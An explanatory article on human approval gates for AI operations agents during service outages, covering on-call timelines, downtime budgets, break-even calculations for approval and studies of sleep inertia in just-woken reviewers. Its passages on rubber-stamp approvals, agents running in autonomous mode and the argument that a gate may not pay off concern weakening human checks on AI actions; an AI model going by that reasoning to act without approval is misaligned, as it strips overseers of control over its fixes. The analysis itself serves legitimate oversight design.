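# Waiting for human approval during outages: added downtime and hurried review

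## What happens between an alarm and an approved fix

Companies that run online services, such as shops, banks and messaging systems, keep engineers on duty day and night. When monitoring software detects that something important has broken, it sends the engineer on duty an urgent automated call or message, called a page. The engineer then finds out what went wrong and gets the service working again. An AI operations agent, which is software built on a language model, can now do a good part of this work by reading the logs, working out a likely cause and proposing a fix.

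Many organisations use an approval gate, a rule that an agent's proposed fix may not run until a person accepts it. According to the paper *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026), most repair systems still depend on manual approval or on narrow fixed rules. If the alarm comes at three in the morning, the approver is probably asleep. The service stays down while they wake, log in and read the proposal, and the mounting downtime gives them a reason to accept the fix without checking it.

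### The people and the agent

The on-call engineer answers pages, often from home. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (SRE, Google's term for keeping services running), lists the engineer's duties as diagnosing, mitigating, fixing or escalating incidents. Mitigating means restoring service, whether or not that repairs the cause, for example by restarting a program, undoing a release or sending traffic elsewhere. How quickly the engineer must respond, and so how close they must stay to a computer, depends on what might break. The chapter gives a response time of five minutes for a network outage that costs revenue, so the engineer must keep a charged, authenticated laptop within arm's reach at all times. It gives 30 minutes for a stuck batch of customer orders, which leaves time for a quick errand.

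In a serious outage, an incident commander directs the response and decides what to try next, though the title varies. Google describes the practice at Evernote, a note-taking company, where the on-call engineer judges how severe an incident is. For the most severe incidents, an "incident manager" is paged, and a scribe and a communications lead are chosen. When a commander is in charge, a risky fix may need their agreement as well, which adds one more person to wait for.

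*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a working example of the agent, Google's AI Operator, which is the first responder to production alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a cause and selects a mitigation. A person must accept the suggestion for critical operations, but the agent acts alone on minor incidents. If it cannot find the cause, it hands the incident to a human and posts its whole investigation for that person to continue. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) divides this kind of work into eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. In the approve stage, a policy determines whether a human must confirm the plan.

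### An outage at three in the morning

In an invented example, an online shop's automated release puts a faulty new version of the checkout program into service at 02:58.

| Time | Event | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | Payments start to fail | |
| 03:02 | Monitoring raises an alarm, which pages the engineer and starts the agent | Detection: 2 minutes |
| 03:04 | The engineer wakes and acknowledges the page | Answering the page: 2 minutes |
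| 03:06 | The agent proposes going back to the previous version | Agent's investigation: 4 minutes, counted from 03:02 |
| 03:11 | The engineer has logged in and opens the proposal | Getting up and logging in: 7 minutes, counted from 03:04 |
| 03:14 | The engineer accepts | Review: 3 minutes |
| 03:16 | The old version is running and payments work | Execution: 2 minutes |
| 03:19 | Payments have stayed normal and the alarm clears | Verification: 3 minutes |

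A backlog of confirmation emails takes until 03:40 to clear, and the shop's developers release a repaired version at 11:00.

An approval gate doesn't affect how long it takes to detect an outage. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) allows two minutes for detection in a worked example for a demanding service, but it can take far longer. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter about Microsoft's Azure cloud, reports that detection took ten times as long when customers noticed the outage before monitoring detected it.

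An engineer acknowledges a page by pressing a button, perhaps while still in bed. Google's engineers typically have five minutes to do this, according to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*. Sometimes the page does not get through. On a Google podcast, an engineer recalled being on call for the company's network in a new building with terrible mobile coverage. Companies plan for this. *How we page ourselves if incident.io goes down* describes a backup provider that pages the engineer if the main system fails to reach anyone within a minute, or if nobody acknowledges in time.

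The seven minutes between acknowledging the page and opening the proposal are a guess, and published illustrations give both shorter and longer times. *Humans aren't fast enough for 4 9's*, from incident.io, a company that sells on-call software, describes an engineer who is awake and logged in one minute after the page, but notes that most people are slower. In Samaddar (2026), *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent*, the engineer has logged in but is still gathering context after 20 minutes, though this is a Microsoft product illustration, not a measurement. Alertness and judgement also lag for a while after waking (sleep inertia), so a person who has just logged in may not be at their best.

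Meanwhile the agent is working. Four minutes is plausible for a simple fault; Papapanagiotou and colleagues say a separate Google system takes about two minutes just to gather context for an alert. Harder cases take longer. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, for example, Somarouthu reports that a diagnosis after a 2:33 a.m. alarm took 13 minutes and 35 seconds.

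An approved fix may not work, so AI Operator waits for a set period after acting. If the alert has not cleared, it investigates again and forms a new plan. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated outage in which the agent proposes a restart, the engineer looks at the plan and authorises it, and the restart fails. The agent then finds that this is the only failing job among healthy neighbours, which points to the program or its configuration. The engineer directs it to the source code, where it finds a faulty configuration change in under two minutes and drafts a correction. The engineer has to review and approve that correction as well, so one outage can require several approvals.

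### Waiting for the engineer and waiting for the decision

Approval latency is the time between a proposed mitigation being ready and a person accepting or rejecting it. In the invented outage, it lasts eight minutes, from 03:06 to 03:14. The engineer takes five minutes to arrive and three to read the proposal. The engineer starts waking at 03:02, but the four minutes before 03:06 don't add to approval latency because the agent hasn't finished its proposal.

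Approval latency can therefore mislead, because it depends on how fast the agent works. If the agent's investigation takes 13 minutes and 35 seconds, as Somarouthu's did, the proposal is ready at 03:15:35. The engineer has been at the keyboard for more than four minutes by then, so approval latency falls to the three minutes of reading, but the shop stays down until about 03:20, longer than before. If the agent needs only one minute, approval latency rises to 11 minutes, but payments come back at 03:16, exactly as they did with the four-minute agent. Once the agent finishes before the engineer arrives, making it faster doesn't shorten the outage as long as the engineer must approve the fix.

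Getting an engineer to respond sooner and making a proposal easier to judge require different remedies. For faster response, the Azure chapter from O'Reilly recommends automated paging and escalation, clear expectations of the people on call, alerts that reach the right engineer the first time, and "follow-the-sun" staffing, in which offices in different time zones share the duty so that whoever answers is in their working day. Better evidence might make a proposal easier to judge. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every tool that an agent uses to offer a dry run, so that a reviewer can see the predicted outcome and how much of the system it would touch before anything changes. Each new proposal needs its own review, but not necessarily another wait for an engineer. If a second proposal arrived at 03:20, the engineer would already be at the keyboard and would need only the time to read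 it.

Standard incident records don't show this division clearly. Azure's engineers split an outage into time to detect, time to engage (until the right engineer is on the scene) and time to fix. The five minutes of waiting for the engineer count as time to engage, and the three minutes of review count as time to fix. Because both categories also include other things, an organisation can record all three times carefully and still not know its approval latency.

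The engineer can shorten only the checking part of those eight minutes, because the wait for their arrival is over by the time they sit down.

### What the approver can answer

In its simplest form, an approval request is a message with two buttons, Approve and Deny. One such message in Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent says that a named program is running slowly because of high memory use, proposes restarting it, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Only people with the administrator role for the agent can approve, so an engineer who is awake and agrees with the fix may still have to find somebody else. Approval also applies only to operations on Azure infrastructure; the agent sends emails and chat messages without it. Microsoft recommends requiring approval for production incidents, but this is a setting, and a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode,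 where the agent acts first and reports afterwards.

The fix starts if the engineer accepts it, but if they reject it, the shop stays down and they have to find another remedy themselves. This makes rejecting a fix difficult at 03:14, even when it is the right decision. Even a fix that looks ordinary can be unsafe. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas point out that undoing a release is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving a configuration change, a problem the approver can catch only by checking for such a change.

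The approver may also want to do something other than approve or reject the fix. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, lists correcting and redirecting the agent among the things a person can do at a gate. AI Operator lets the on-call engineer comment on each step of the investigation or redirect the agent. Asking for more evidence is often sensible when a proposal is poorly supported, but payments keep failing while the agent looks for it.

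If nobody answers, a strict gate blocks the fix just as a refusal would, even though no one has judged it. The outage then lasts until a backup engineer responds or the first one wakes.

### Counting the downtime

An availability target is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service is supposed to work. The downtime the target allows is the error budget, so a 99.99% target leaves a budget of 0.01%. Google's *Availability Table* converts these percentages into time.

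| Availability target | Downtime allowed per year | Downtime allowed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.32 minutes |

Treynor and colleagues explain that a Google team that has used up its budget stops releasing changes until the budget recovers, except for urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the overrun. The shop's 16 minutes without payments fit within the monthly budget at 99.9% availability, but at 99.99% the eight minutes of approval latency alone exceed it.

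Google usually measures availability by failed requests rather than by time, according to *Embracing Risk*, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. A service that handles 2.5 million requests in a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target. By this measure, a shop with customers in one country uses less of its budget in an outage at night than in the same outage at noon, because fewer people are buying. The time of day makes no such difference for a service with customers everywhere.

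Organisations measure how quickly they recover by averaging over many incidents. MTTM, mean time to mitigate, is the average time until service is restored. MTTR usually stands for mean time to recovery or to repair, the average time until the system is fully back to normal. In practice, the labels are used inconsistently. *Incident Metrics*, a page in the software company GitLab's handbook, defines MTTR as the time from the start of customer impact to its mitigation, and uses the median rather than the mean. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* visual guide distinguishes mitigation, when the severe impact stops, from recovery, when the system is operating normally. Sources also differ on the starting point. The Azure chapter measures from when customers first feel the impact, whereas *FixItFlow* (2026), a study of incidents at Microsoft, measures from detection.

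For the shop, recovery took 14 minutes from detection to working payments, 16 minutes if measured from the first failure, 40 minutes if recovery includes the emails, and eight hours if it means the repaired release. A claim that an agent cut MTTR by some percentage therefore means little unless it states the start and end points. The choice of average matters too, because one ten-hour outage can raise the mean considerably while barely changing the median. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to argue that MTTR and MTTM are poorly suited to judging whether a change has improved anything.

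### Two problems for the evidence

If the agent had acted at 03:06, payments would have worked at 03:08 instead of 03:16, so waiting for approval added eight minutes of downtime. That holds only because the proposed fix was right. If going back to the old version had damaged the order records, a refusal at 03:14 could have saved hours. In 2017, Treynor and colleagues warned that putting people into a mitigation plan substantially raises the risk of missing a tight target, and they advised teams to trigger safe rollbacks automatically if they trusted their monitoring. Their advice concerned rollbacks that engineers had prepared in advance, whereas an agent chooses its fix during the outage and the choice can be wrong.

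The other problem is that a hurried reviewer may check less. A rubber-stamp approval is one given without any check that could have led to refusal. In the shop's records it would look like an improvement, because review would take a few seconds instead of three minutes and service would return sooner. But the shop would still have waited the five minutes, and a bad proposal would have gone through just as it would with no approval step.

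## Calculation: how much downtime an approval adds

A wait of several minutes can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much downtime the service is allowed, how often it fails and how much of it fails at once. Treynor and colleagues worked through these quantities for an imaginary service in 2017. Their example doesn't involve an AI agent, but it shows how much time is available for an approval.

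### A year at 99.99%

The service has an availability target of 99.99%, so it may be down for 0.01% of the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 53 minutes. It depends on five other services, each with a target of 99.999%, and it fails whenever one of them fails. Treynor and colleagues set aside 26 minutes a year for those failures, which leaves 27 for the service's own faults.

They expect four outages a year from the service's own faults. The service runs as five separate parts, called shards, that cannot take over each other's work. One outage stops all five shards and the other three stop one shard each, so together they count as 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 complete outages. Dividing 27 minutes by 1.6 gives about 17 minutes per outage. That allows two minutes to detect the fault, five for the on-call engineer to start investigating, and ten to mitigate the fault effectively.

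Suppose an agent has a fix ready in each outage and waits six minutes for approval. Over the year, the waiting takes up 6 × 1.6 = 9.6 of the 27 minutes, more than a third. The complete outage accounts for six of those 9.6 minutes and each small outage for 1.2. If the other steps already take the full 17 minutes, each outage lasts 23 minutes, and the yearly total, including the 26 minutes for other services, rises to about 63, which is ten minutes over the service's target.

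That is the added downtime compared with an agent that acts alone. A team whose engineers handle outages by hand already allows five minutes for someone to respond. If it adds an agent that needs approval, part of the six-minute wait falls within those five minutes, and outages may not get longer.

A team can also make up the time elsewhere. Treynor and colleagues list three ways to improve availability: have fewer outages, make each one affect less of the service, or recover faster. If the worst outage stopped half the service instead of all of it, the four outages would count as 1.1 complete ones. At 23 minutes per complete outage, they would use 25.3 minutes, back within the 27.

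The same 9.6 minutes of waiting weigh very differently at other targets.

| Availability target | Downtime allowed per year | Share used by 9.6 minutes of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes | 2% |
| 99.95% | 4 hours 23 minutes | 4% |
| 99.99% | 52 minutes 36 seconds | 18% |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes 16 seconds | 183% |

Treynor and colleagues say that some of Google's global cloud services have an internal target of 99.999% availability. At that target, a six-minute wait for approval during a complete outage exceeds the downtime allowed for a whole year. This is why they recommend automating rollbacks and failover, the switch to a backup.

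Waiting for approval adds little to the length of very long incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of production incidents in systems that run AI models for users, reports that a quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025, and longer than about 49 hours in May. A six-minute wait is 0.3% of 32 hours, so removing the approval step would barely shorten these incidents.

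### A month with four minutes to spare

Whether an outage breaks an availability target also depends on the period over which the company counts downtime. A 17-minute outage is within the yearly allowance at 99.99%, but the quarterly allowance is only about 13 minutes, according to Google's *Being On-Call*. The allowance for an average month is 4 minutes 23 seconds. A company that promises its customers 99.99% every month cannot carry unused minutes forward to a later month.

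*Humans aren't fast enough for 4 9's* describes one such night second by second. At 03:00:00 the main database can no longer write to its disk. Monitoring confirms the problem with three readings in a row and, at 03:00:16, pages the engineer, who wakes and acknowledges the page. A minute later they have logged in and are looking at the alert. They find the runbook, the written instructions for this kind of fault, at 03:02:00 and finish skimming it at 03:03:15. They spend another 45 seconds checking the command and the database name, then press enter at 03:04:00. The backup database takes over, and the service works again at 03:04:35.

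Nothing went wrong, and the service still missed its target by 12 seconds, even with the optimistic one minute for logging in.

The repair took 35 seconds. The engineer spent most of the remaining time finding, reading and checking instructions, and an agent could do much of that while the engineer gets up. If a proposal were on the screen at 03:01:16, the engineer could study it for two and a half minutes, approve it and still meet the target. The invented shop's engineer reached the proposal nine minutes after the alarm, too late to meet the target however much the agent had prepared.

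An engineer could most easily save the missing 12 seconds by skipping the 45-second check, and has a reason to do so when the allowance has nearly run out. But acting on the wrong database would probably add far more than 12 seconds of downtime.

incident.io sells an AI agent of its own, yet the article doesn't recommend letting an agent make the repair unsupervised to save the four minutes. An agent also needs time to reason, write a change, test it and put it into production. The article prefers older kinds of automation, such as automatic failover, that keep a service alive for 15 to 30 minutes so that a person can check what happened without hurrying. Approval is also irrelevant when the fault lies with a supplier. In January 2025 a Google messaging service that incident.io relied on went down for about seven minutes, and that alone put the company over its monthly limit.

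### When to send the page

Paging the engineer earlier can shorten approval latency without hurrying anyone. Let *h* be the minutes from the page until the engineer opens the proposal, *a* the minutes the agent needs to investigate and prepare a fix, and *v* the minutes the engineer spends reviewing it.

If the page goes out at the alarm, the engineer gets up while the agent works. The fix is ready after *a* minutes and the engineer arrives after *h*, so review starts at whichever comes later. Approval latency is

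max(0, *h* − *a*) + *v*

where the first term is zero if the agent takes longer than the engineer. If the page goes out only when the fix is ready, the engineer's whole journey to the keyboard comes afterwards, and approval latency is

*h* + *v*

If an engineer takes six minutes to arrive, an agent takes ten to prepare a fix, and the review takes two, paging the engineer at the alarm gives an approval latency of two minutes. Paging when the fix is ready gives eight. The early page therefore restores service six minutes sooner, with no less care in the review. In general, it saves the engineer's arrival time *h* or the agent's preparation time *a*, whichever is smaller.

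Paging early saves less time when the agent is fast. Microsoft says in its product documentation that its agent finds a root cause in two to five minutes, though this is not a measured result. If the agent takes two minutes (*a* = 2), latency is six minutes with an early page and eight with a late one. In the tests in *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a study of automated recovery, the language model took about 13 seconds, so almost all of an engineer's arrival time would have counted as waiting. Some of those faults needed neither an agent nor an approver. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines, restarts failed programs by itself, and for services that restart quickly, the agent's 13 seconds made recovery 2.3 times slower than with Kubernetes alone.

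Current products allow for both kinds of timing. *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*, from the on-call software company PagerDuty, describes an agent that a company can put on call alongside its engineers and that starts investigating as soon as an incident begins. PagerDuty's engineering blog also describes using an agent to classify whether an incident needs a person. Google's AI Alert, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, falls between the two because it gathers context for two minutes before a person sees the alert. For the six-minute engineer, that delay adds no downtime if the agent needs eight minutes or more to prepare a fix. If the agent needs six minutes or less, the delay adds two full minutes, unless the extra context shortens the investigation or the review.

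Paging at the alarm also wakes people for false alarms. If one alarm in four is a real outage, the early page in the example above saves six minutes of downtime for every four pages, and three of the four wake someone needlessly. Google warns that frequent minor alerts tire engineers, who may then pay less attention to serious ones. Paging earlier could therefore shorten the wait for approval but make the review worse.

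A different risk of letting an agent decide whom to wake is that it may wrongly dismiss an outage, proposing no fix and waking nobody who could find one. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated security monitoring at a large technology company and found that a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also dismissed 31–44% of the real attacks. The rate for outages could be much lower, because attackers try to stay hidden, while outages are usually visible.

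The formula applies to one outage at a time, and putting averages into it gives too low an answer. Suppose the agent always takes ten minutes, and the engineer arrives after two minutes on half of all nights and after 18 on the other half. The agent then waits eight minutes for the engineer on half of the nights, or four minutes on average. Using the engineer's average arrival time, which is also ten minutes, would give a wait of zero.

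### When the wait pays for itself

Waiting reduces downtime overall only if the approver stops enough bad fixes. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a general way to make this kind of choice. They compare the expected value of using a person with that of using automation, based on how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, what the errors cost and how common failures are. The calculation for an approval gate needs six quantities:

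- *p*, the chance that a proposed fix is wrong
- *c*, the share of wrong fixes that the approver catches
- *H*, the extra downtime that a wrong fix causes
- *w*, the wait for approval
- *r*, the share of good fixes that the approver refuses
- *D*, the delay that each such refusal causes

Without a gate, wrong fixes add *pH* minutes to the average outage. With one, every outage is longer by *w*, the wrong fixes that get past the approver add *p*(1 − *c*)*H*, and mistaken refusals add (1 − *p*)*rD*. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the gate reduces expected downtime when

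*pcH* > *w* + (1 − *p*)*rD*

The left side is the downtime that the approver prevents and the right side is the downtime that approval causes.

*H* includes only the damage beyond what would have happened if the approver had refused the fix, because the service stays down after a refusal too. It may be a few minutes for a pointless restart, but it could be a day for a rollback that corrupts a shop's order records.

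As an illustration, suppose one proposal in 20 is wrong (*p* = 0.05), the wait is six minutes and approvers never refuse a good fix. If they catch 60% of the wrong ones, requiring approval reduces total downtime only when the average wrong fix would add more than 6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6) = 200 minutes. If hurry cuts the share caught to 10%, the threshold rises to 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. The next table adds the two- and eight-minute waits from the paging example.

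| Wait for approval | Break-even *H* if approvers catch 60% | Break-even *H* if approvers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 67 minutes | 400 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 200 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 267 minutes | 1,600 minutes |

Sending the page earlier therefore shortens outages and also cuts the break-even point to a quarter of what it was, so approval becomes worthwhile for much milder errors. Mistaken refusals raise the break-even point, though not by much if they are infrequent and add little delay. If approvers refuse one good fix in 20 and each refusal adds 20 minutes, the break-even point rises from 200 minutes to 232.

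One outage at Amazon Web Services that involved an AI agent lasted 13 hours, or 780 minutes. If wrong fixes typically added that much downtime, a six-minute wait for approval would be well worth it with careful approvers, but not with approvers who catch one error in ten.

An organisation can break even on downtime over many years and still dislike the gate, because the gate adds downtime every year but prevents it only occasionally. Treynor and colleagues' service has four outages a year, so if one proposal in 20 is wrong, it would see a wrong one about once in five years. In most years the gate would add 9.6 minutes of downtime and prevent none. Then in one year it might prevent a complete outage of 200 minutes, nearly four times the annual downtime budget. A manager with a yearly target would usually do better without the gate.

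### How long to look

In that calculation, *c* fell from 60% to 10% while the wait stayed at six minutes. A real approver who hurries also saves time, so a fair comparison has to count both effects. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, offers a way to do it. He treats checking as a search. If an error is present and takes *κ* minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *v* minutes is

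1 − e^(−*v*/*κ*)

Approvers find the most errors in the first minute of checking and fewer in each further minute. If a two-minute review catches 60% of wrong fixes, *κ* is about 2.2 minutes, and an approver who catches only 10% has looked for about 14 seconds. Russo (2026), in *New enhancements to PagerDuty's SRE Agent*, presents a similarly brief review as normal use. In her example, the responder clicks the button to run the agent's suggestion "after a quick gut check".

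When the review shrinks from two minutes to 14 seconds, the six-minute wait falls only to about 4.2 minutes, because the engineer still needs four minutes to arrive after the fix is ready. The shorter review saves less than two minutes but makes the gate much harder to justify, since the break-even point rises from 200 minutes to about 850.

Lijo's model also shows that expected downtime is lowest when the review lasts *κ* ln(*pH*/*κ*) minutes. After that, another minute of checking adds more downtime than it is expected to save by catching an error. If one fix in 20 is wrong (*p* = 0.05) and a wrong fix adds ten hours of downtime (*H* = 600 minutes), the best review lasts nearly six minutes. The formula leaves out the time the engineer takes to reach the keyboard, because that time has passed before the review starts.

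An approver who trusts the agent too much will stop checking sooner. Suppose they believe that one proposal in 200 is wrong when the true figure is one in 20. By the same formula, they check for about 42 seconds. They save five minutes on each approval, but once missed errors are included, expected downtime rises by almost 15 minutes per outage. Lijo ran a small test of this effect with AI reviewers checking AI-written briefs. When he told the reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. No people took part, so the test illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how engineers behave at night.

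The exact minutes depend on the assumed search curve. When Lijo tried other curves, his formula for the best checking time no longer held, but too much trust still never slowed the work or improved it. His original curve also implies that anyone who looks long enough will find the error. That is too optimistic for outages, because the proposal may omit the decisive fact, such as a configuration change that makes a rollback unsafe.

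### Rare disasters and missing numbers

The break-even formula uses one average for the damage and one for the share of errors caught, so it can give the wrong answer when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose that 50 of the fixes proposed in 1,000 outages are wrong. Forty-five of them would add ten minutes of downtime each and five would add 40 hours each, an average of 249 minutes. A six-minute wait for approval in every outage adds 6,000 minutes in total.

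One approver catches all 45 minor errors but misses the five disasters. They catch 90% of the wrong fixes, so the formula clearly favours the gate, but they prevent only 450 minutes of downtime. Another approver catches only the five disasters, which prevents 12,000 minutes of downtime, yet the formula goes against the gate because their catch rate is 10%. Calculating *pcH* separately for each kind of error and adding the results corrects this. An organisation then needs to know whether its approvers catch the dangerous mistakes, which an overall catch rate doesn't show.

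The damage an action causes also depends on the circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of taking a group of servers out of use, which may be safe at a quiet hour but risky when the region is busiest. They also warn that an agent's mistakes can spread faster and further than a human operator's. Estimates of *H* based on past human errors may therefore be too low.

Wrong fixes are also not always independent of each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simple cost model in which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of reviewing it, the lowest-cost policy is to review nothing if errors don't spread, but about 92% of actions if they do. The inputs are assumed, not estimated from data, but the size of the change matters for an agent that makes several attempts in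 one outage, each building on the last.

A wrong fix can also delete customers' data or expose it to strangers without causing any downtime. One way to include such losses is to do the calculation in money. Russo cites a survey by PagerDuty, which sells products to reduce downtime, in which over a third of companies reported losing $500,000 per hour of downtime. At that rate, a six-minute wait costs $50,000. If one fix in 20 is wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones, requiring approval saves money when the average wrong fix would do more than about $1.7 million of damage of all kinds. This method works less well for losses that are hard to price, such as medical records that no one can restore.

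The hardest problem is that organisations seldom know *p* or *c*. Lijo uses the standard statistical rule that one needs about 3/*q* checked cases without an error to be 95% confident that an error rate is below *q*. Showing that fewer than one proposal in 20 is wrong therefore takes about 60 correct proposals in a row. Treynor and colleagues' service, with four outages a year, would need 15 years to collect them. *Rebooting Microreboot* reports no harmful actions in 90 test runs. By the same rule, the error rate could still be about 3%, and this limit applies only to faults like those in the tests.

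The method used to score an agent can also distort *p*. At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues count a mitigation as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded answer, down to the program and version. This helps catch vague suggestions, but a different fix might also have worked, so the share of mismatches could overstate the share of fixes that would do harm.

Measuring *c* takes longer still, because only wrong proposals show whether an approver catches errors. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, the same 60 proposals would include about three errors. An approver who stopped one of the three might usually catch 60% of errors, or only 10%.

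## Experiments: decisions made just after waking

An approver who has just woken may miss an error that they would catch at noon, because of sleep inertia, which slows reactions and weakens memory, reasoning and judgement after waking. *I Want to Be Safe and Not Still Half Asleep* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) says that sleep inertia typically lasts 15 to 30 minutes, though in some studies performance took two or three hours to settle.

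Just after waking, a person may manage to press a button and do little else. *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* (McFarlane, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) quotes a firefighter who answered a pager during an emergency and fell asleep again with the pager in hand. On-call software would record that page as acknowledged, so a system that calls a backup engineer only when a page goes unacknowledged would not call one.

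### How long it lasts and what makes it worse

Recovery is fastest at the start and then slows. *Time course of sleep inertia dissipation in human performance and alertness* (1999) describes tests of people during the first four hours after an ordinary eight-hour night. The gap between their performance and its normal level shrank along an exponential curve, so the share of the gap left after *t* minutes was

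e^(−*t*/*τ*)

*τ* was about 70 minutes for mental performance and about 40 minutes for how alert people felt. Based on these figures, about 65% of the original performance gap remained half an hour after waking.

That looks hard to reconcile with the usual estimate of 15 to 30 minutes. One likely reason is that the estimates measure different things. Someone who wakes naturally in the morning may start with a gap so small that two-thirds of it makes no practical difference. A study with a dozen participants may also fail to detect it.

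Sleep inertia tends to be worse after waking from deep sleep, after earlier sleep loss, and in the small hours. For people who normally sleep from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* puts the worst time at about 3 to 5 a.m. Sleep inertia is also worse after waking to an alarm than after waking naturally, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*. An on-call engineer who is already short of sleep could face all four conditions at once.

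### Fighting a simulated fire from bed

The laboratory task most like handling an outage is a game about forest fires. Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck, psychologists at Victoria University in Melbourne, used it in an experiment reported in *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (Fire Code Reform Centre, 1997). Twelve people aged 18 to 30 spent a night in a sleep laboratory. A recorded fire alarm, at 75 decibels by the pillow, woke each of them twice, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly.

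After each waking they played Fire Chief, a computer game in which the player uses one truck and one helicopter to protect trees and ten houses. Two fires were burning at the start, a third broke out halfway through, the wind kept changing, and the vehicles had to refill at dams. Everyone played ten three-minute games in a row. They had practised beforehand and also played ten games while fully awake, half of them before going to bed and half after breakfast.

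A player's score was the share of the landscape that survived, minus the share that would have survived if the player had done nothing. In the first three minutes after waking from deep sleep, people scored 16%, compared with 33% when fully awake. The table gives their scores as a percentage of the fully awake score.

| Minutes after waking | After deep sleep | After REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 51% | 65% |
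| 3–6 | 75% | 83% |
| 6–9 | 68% | 97% |
| 9–12 | 74% | 75% |
| 12–15 | 96% | No loss |

After deep sleep, the loss was statistically significant in each of the first four games. After REM sleep, it was significant only in the first and fourth. Pisani and Bruck suggest that people who wake from REM sleep can make themselves alert for a few minutes by effort but then tire, although with only 12 participants, the loss in the fourth game may be due to chance. They found no significant difference between the two conditions, so their experiment doesn't settle whether waking from deep sleep harms decisions more than waking from REM sleep.

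In the 1999 journal version, Bruck and Pisani reported that the impairment lasted at least 30 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with a score of 96% in the fifth game, unless performance dropped again later. The evidence for a large loss in the first few minutes is stronger.

The players stayed in bed in very dim light, and the alarm stopped as soon as they were awake, whereas an engineer gets up, turns on a lamp and has a real outage to worry about. Pisani and Bruck thought that activity and bright light might reduce the impairment, but ordinary activity may not be enough. In the 1999 tests of people waking after a full night's sleep, those who got up, showered, ate breakfast and sat in normal room light were still significantly impaired, as were those who stayed in bed in near darkness.

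### Adding numbers by day and by night

Practice doesn't protect people from sleep inertia. In *Effects of sleep inertia on cognition*, Wertz, Ronda and Czeisler (2006) had healthy volunteers add random two-digit numbers. The nine people in the analysis had slept eight hours a night for weeks and had done the test hundreds of times. They still did worse just after waking than after a night without sleep (26 hours awake, according to HealthDay's *Science Probes the Awakening Brain*).

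Participants did worst in the first three minutes after waking. The worst effects had generally gone within ten minutes, though traces lasted up to two hours, according to CU Boulder's *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation*. Kenneth Wright, who led the study, said that sleep inertia could briefly be as bad as being legally drunk. The experiment did not involve alcohol, and the comparison relies on earlier research that likened a sleepless night to intoxication. Wright also cited research by Thomas Balkin and colleagues, who found that the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in problem solving, takes longer than other areas to recover after sleep.

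Those volunteers woke after a full night, whereas a page can come in the middle of one. The two are hard to compare fairly because someone who wakes at 3 a.m. has usually also slept less than someone who wakes at 7 a.m. In *An endogenous circadian rhythm in sleep inertia results in greatest cognitive impairment*, Scheer, Shea and colleagues (2008) separated the effect of time of night from that of sleep length by having 12 adults live through seven 28-hour "days". The body's internal clock cannot follow such a long day and keeps to roughly 24 hours, so the volunteers' sleep gradually fell at every point of its cycle while their ratio of sleep to waking stayed the same.

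A sound woke the volunteers three times in each sleep period. They did two-minute addition tests over the next 20 minutes, and the researchers measured how much their scores changed as they woke up. This change was 3.6 times larger in the body's night (about 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. for these volunteers) than in its afternoon (about 3 to 7 p.m.). Scheer and colleagues first analyzed only the 110 wakings from one stage of light sleep, so that differences in sleep stage would not affect the result, but the pattern held when they included the other wakings.

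A normal morning is a more useful comparison than the afternoon, when few engineers are asleep. Scheer said in a hospital news release, quoted by HealthDay (2008), that the impairment was twice as large at night as at the usual time of waking. The nine volunteers in Wertz and colleagues' test may therefore have been less impaired than an engineer woken at 3 a.m.

### Anaesthetists on the night shift

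Raymond Matthews, a sleep researcher at the University of South Australia, and his colleagues followed 43 anaesthetists over 75 night shifts in intensive care at a large Swedish hospital. The doctors wore portable sleep monitors during naps and, on waking, took short tests of attention, memory and mental arithmetic in random order. The medical news site the limbic reported the study from a conference in 2019.

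The doctors did significantly worse on tests in the first six minutes after waking than on all the others. After deep sleep, the impairment lasted nine minutes. Performance was back to normal within about 12 minutes. The news account gives no scores, so the size of the impairment isn't clear from it. *Sleep inertia in physicians working on‐call night shifts* (2019), published in the *Journal of Sleep Research* the same year, appears to be the conference abstract and not a full paper.

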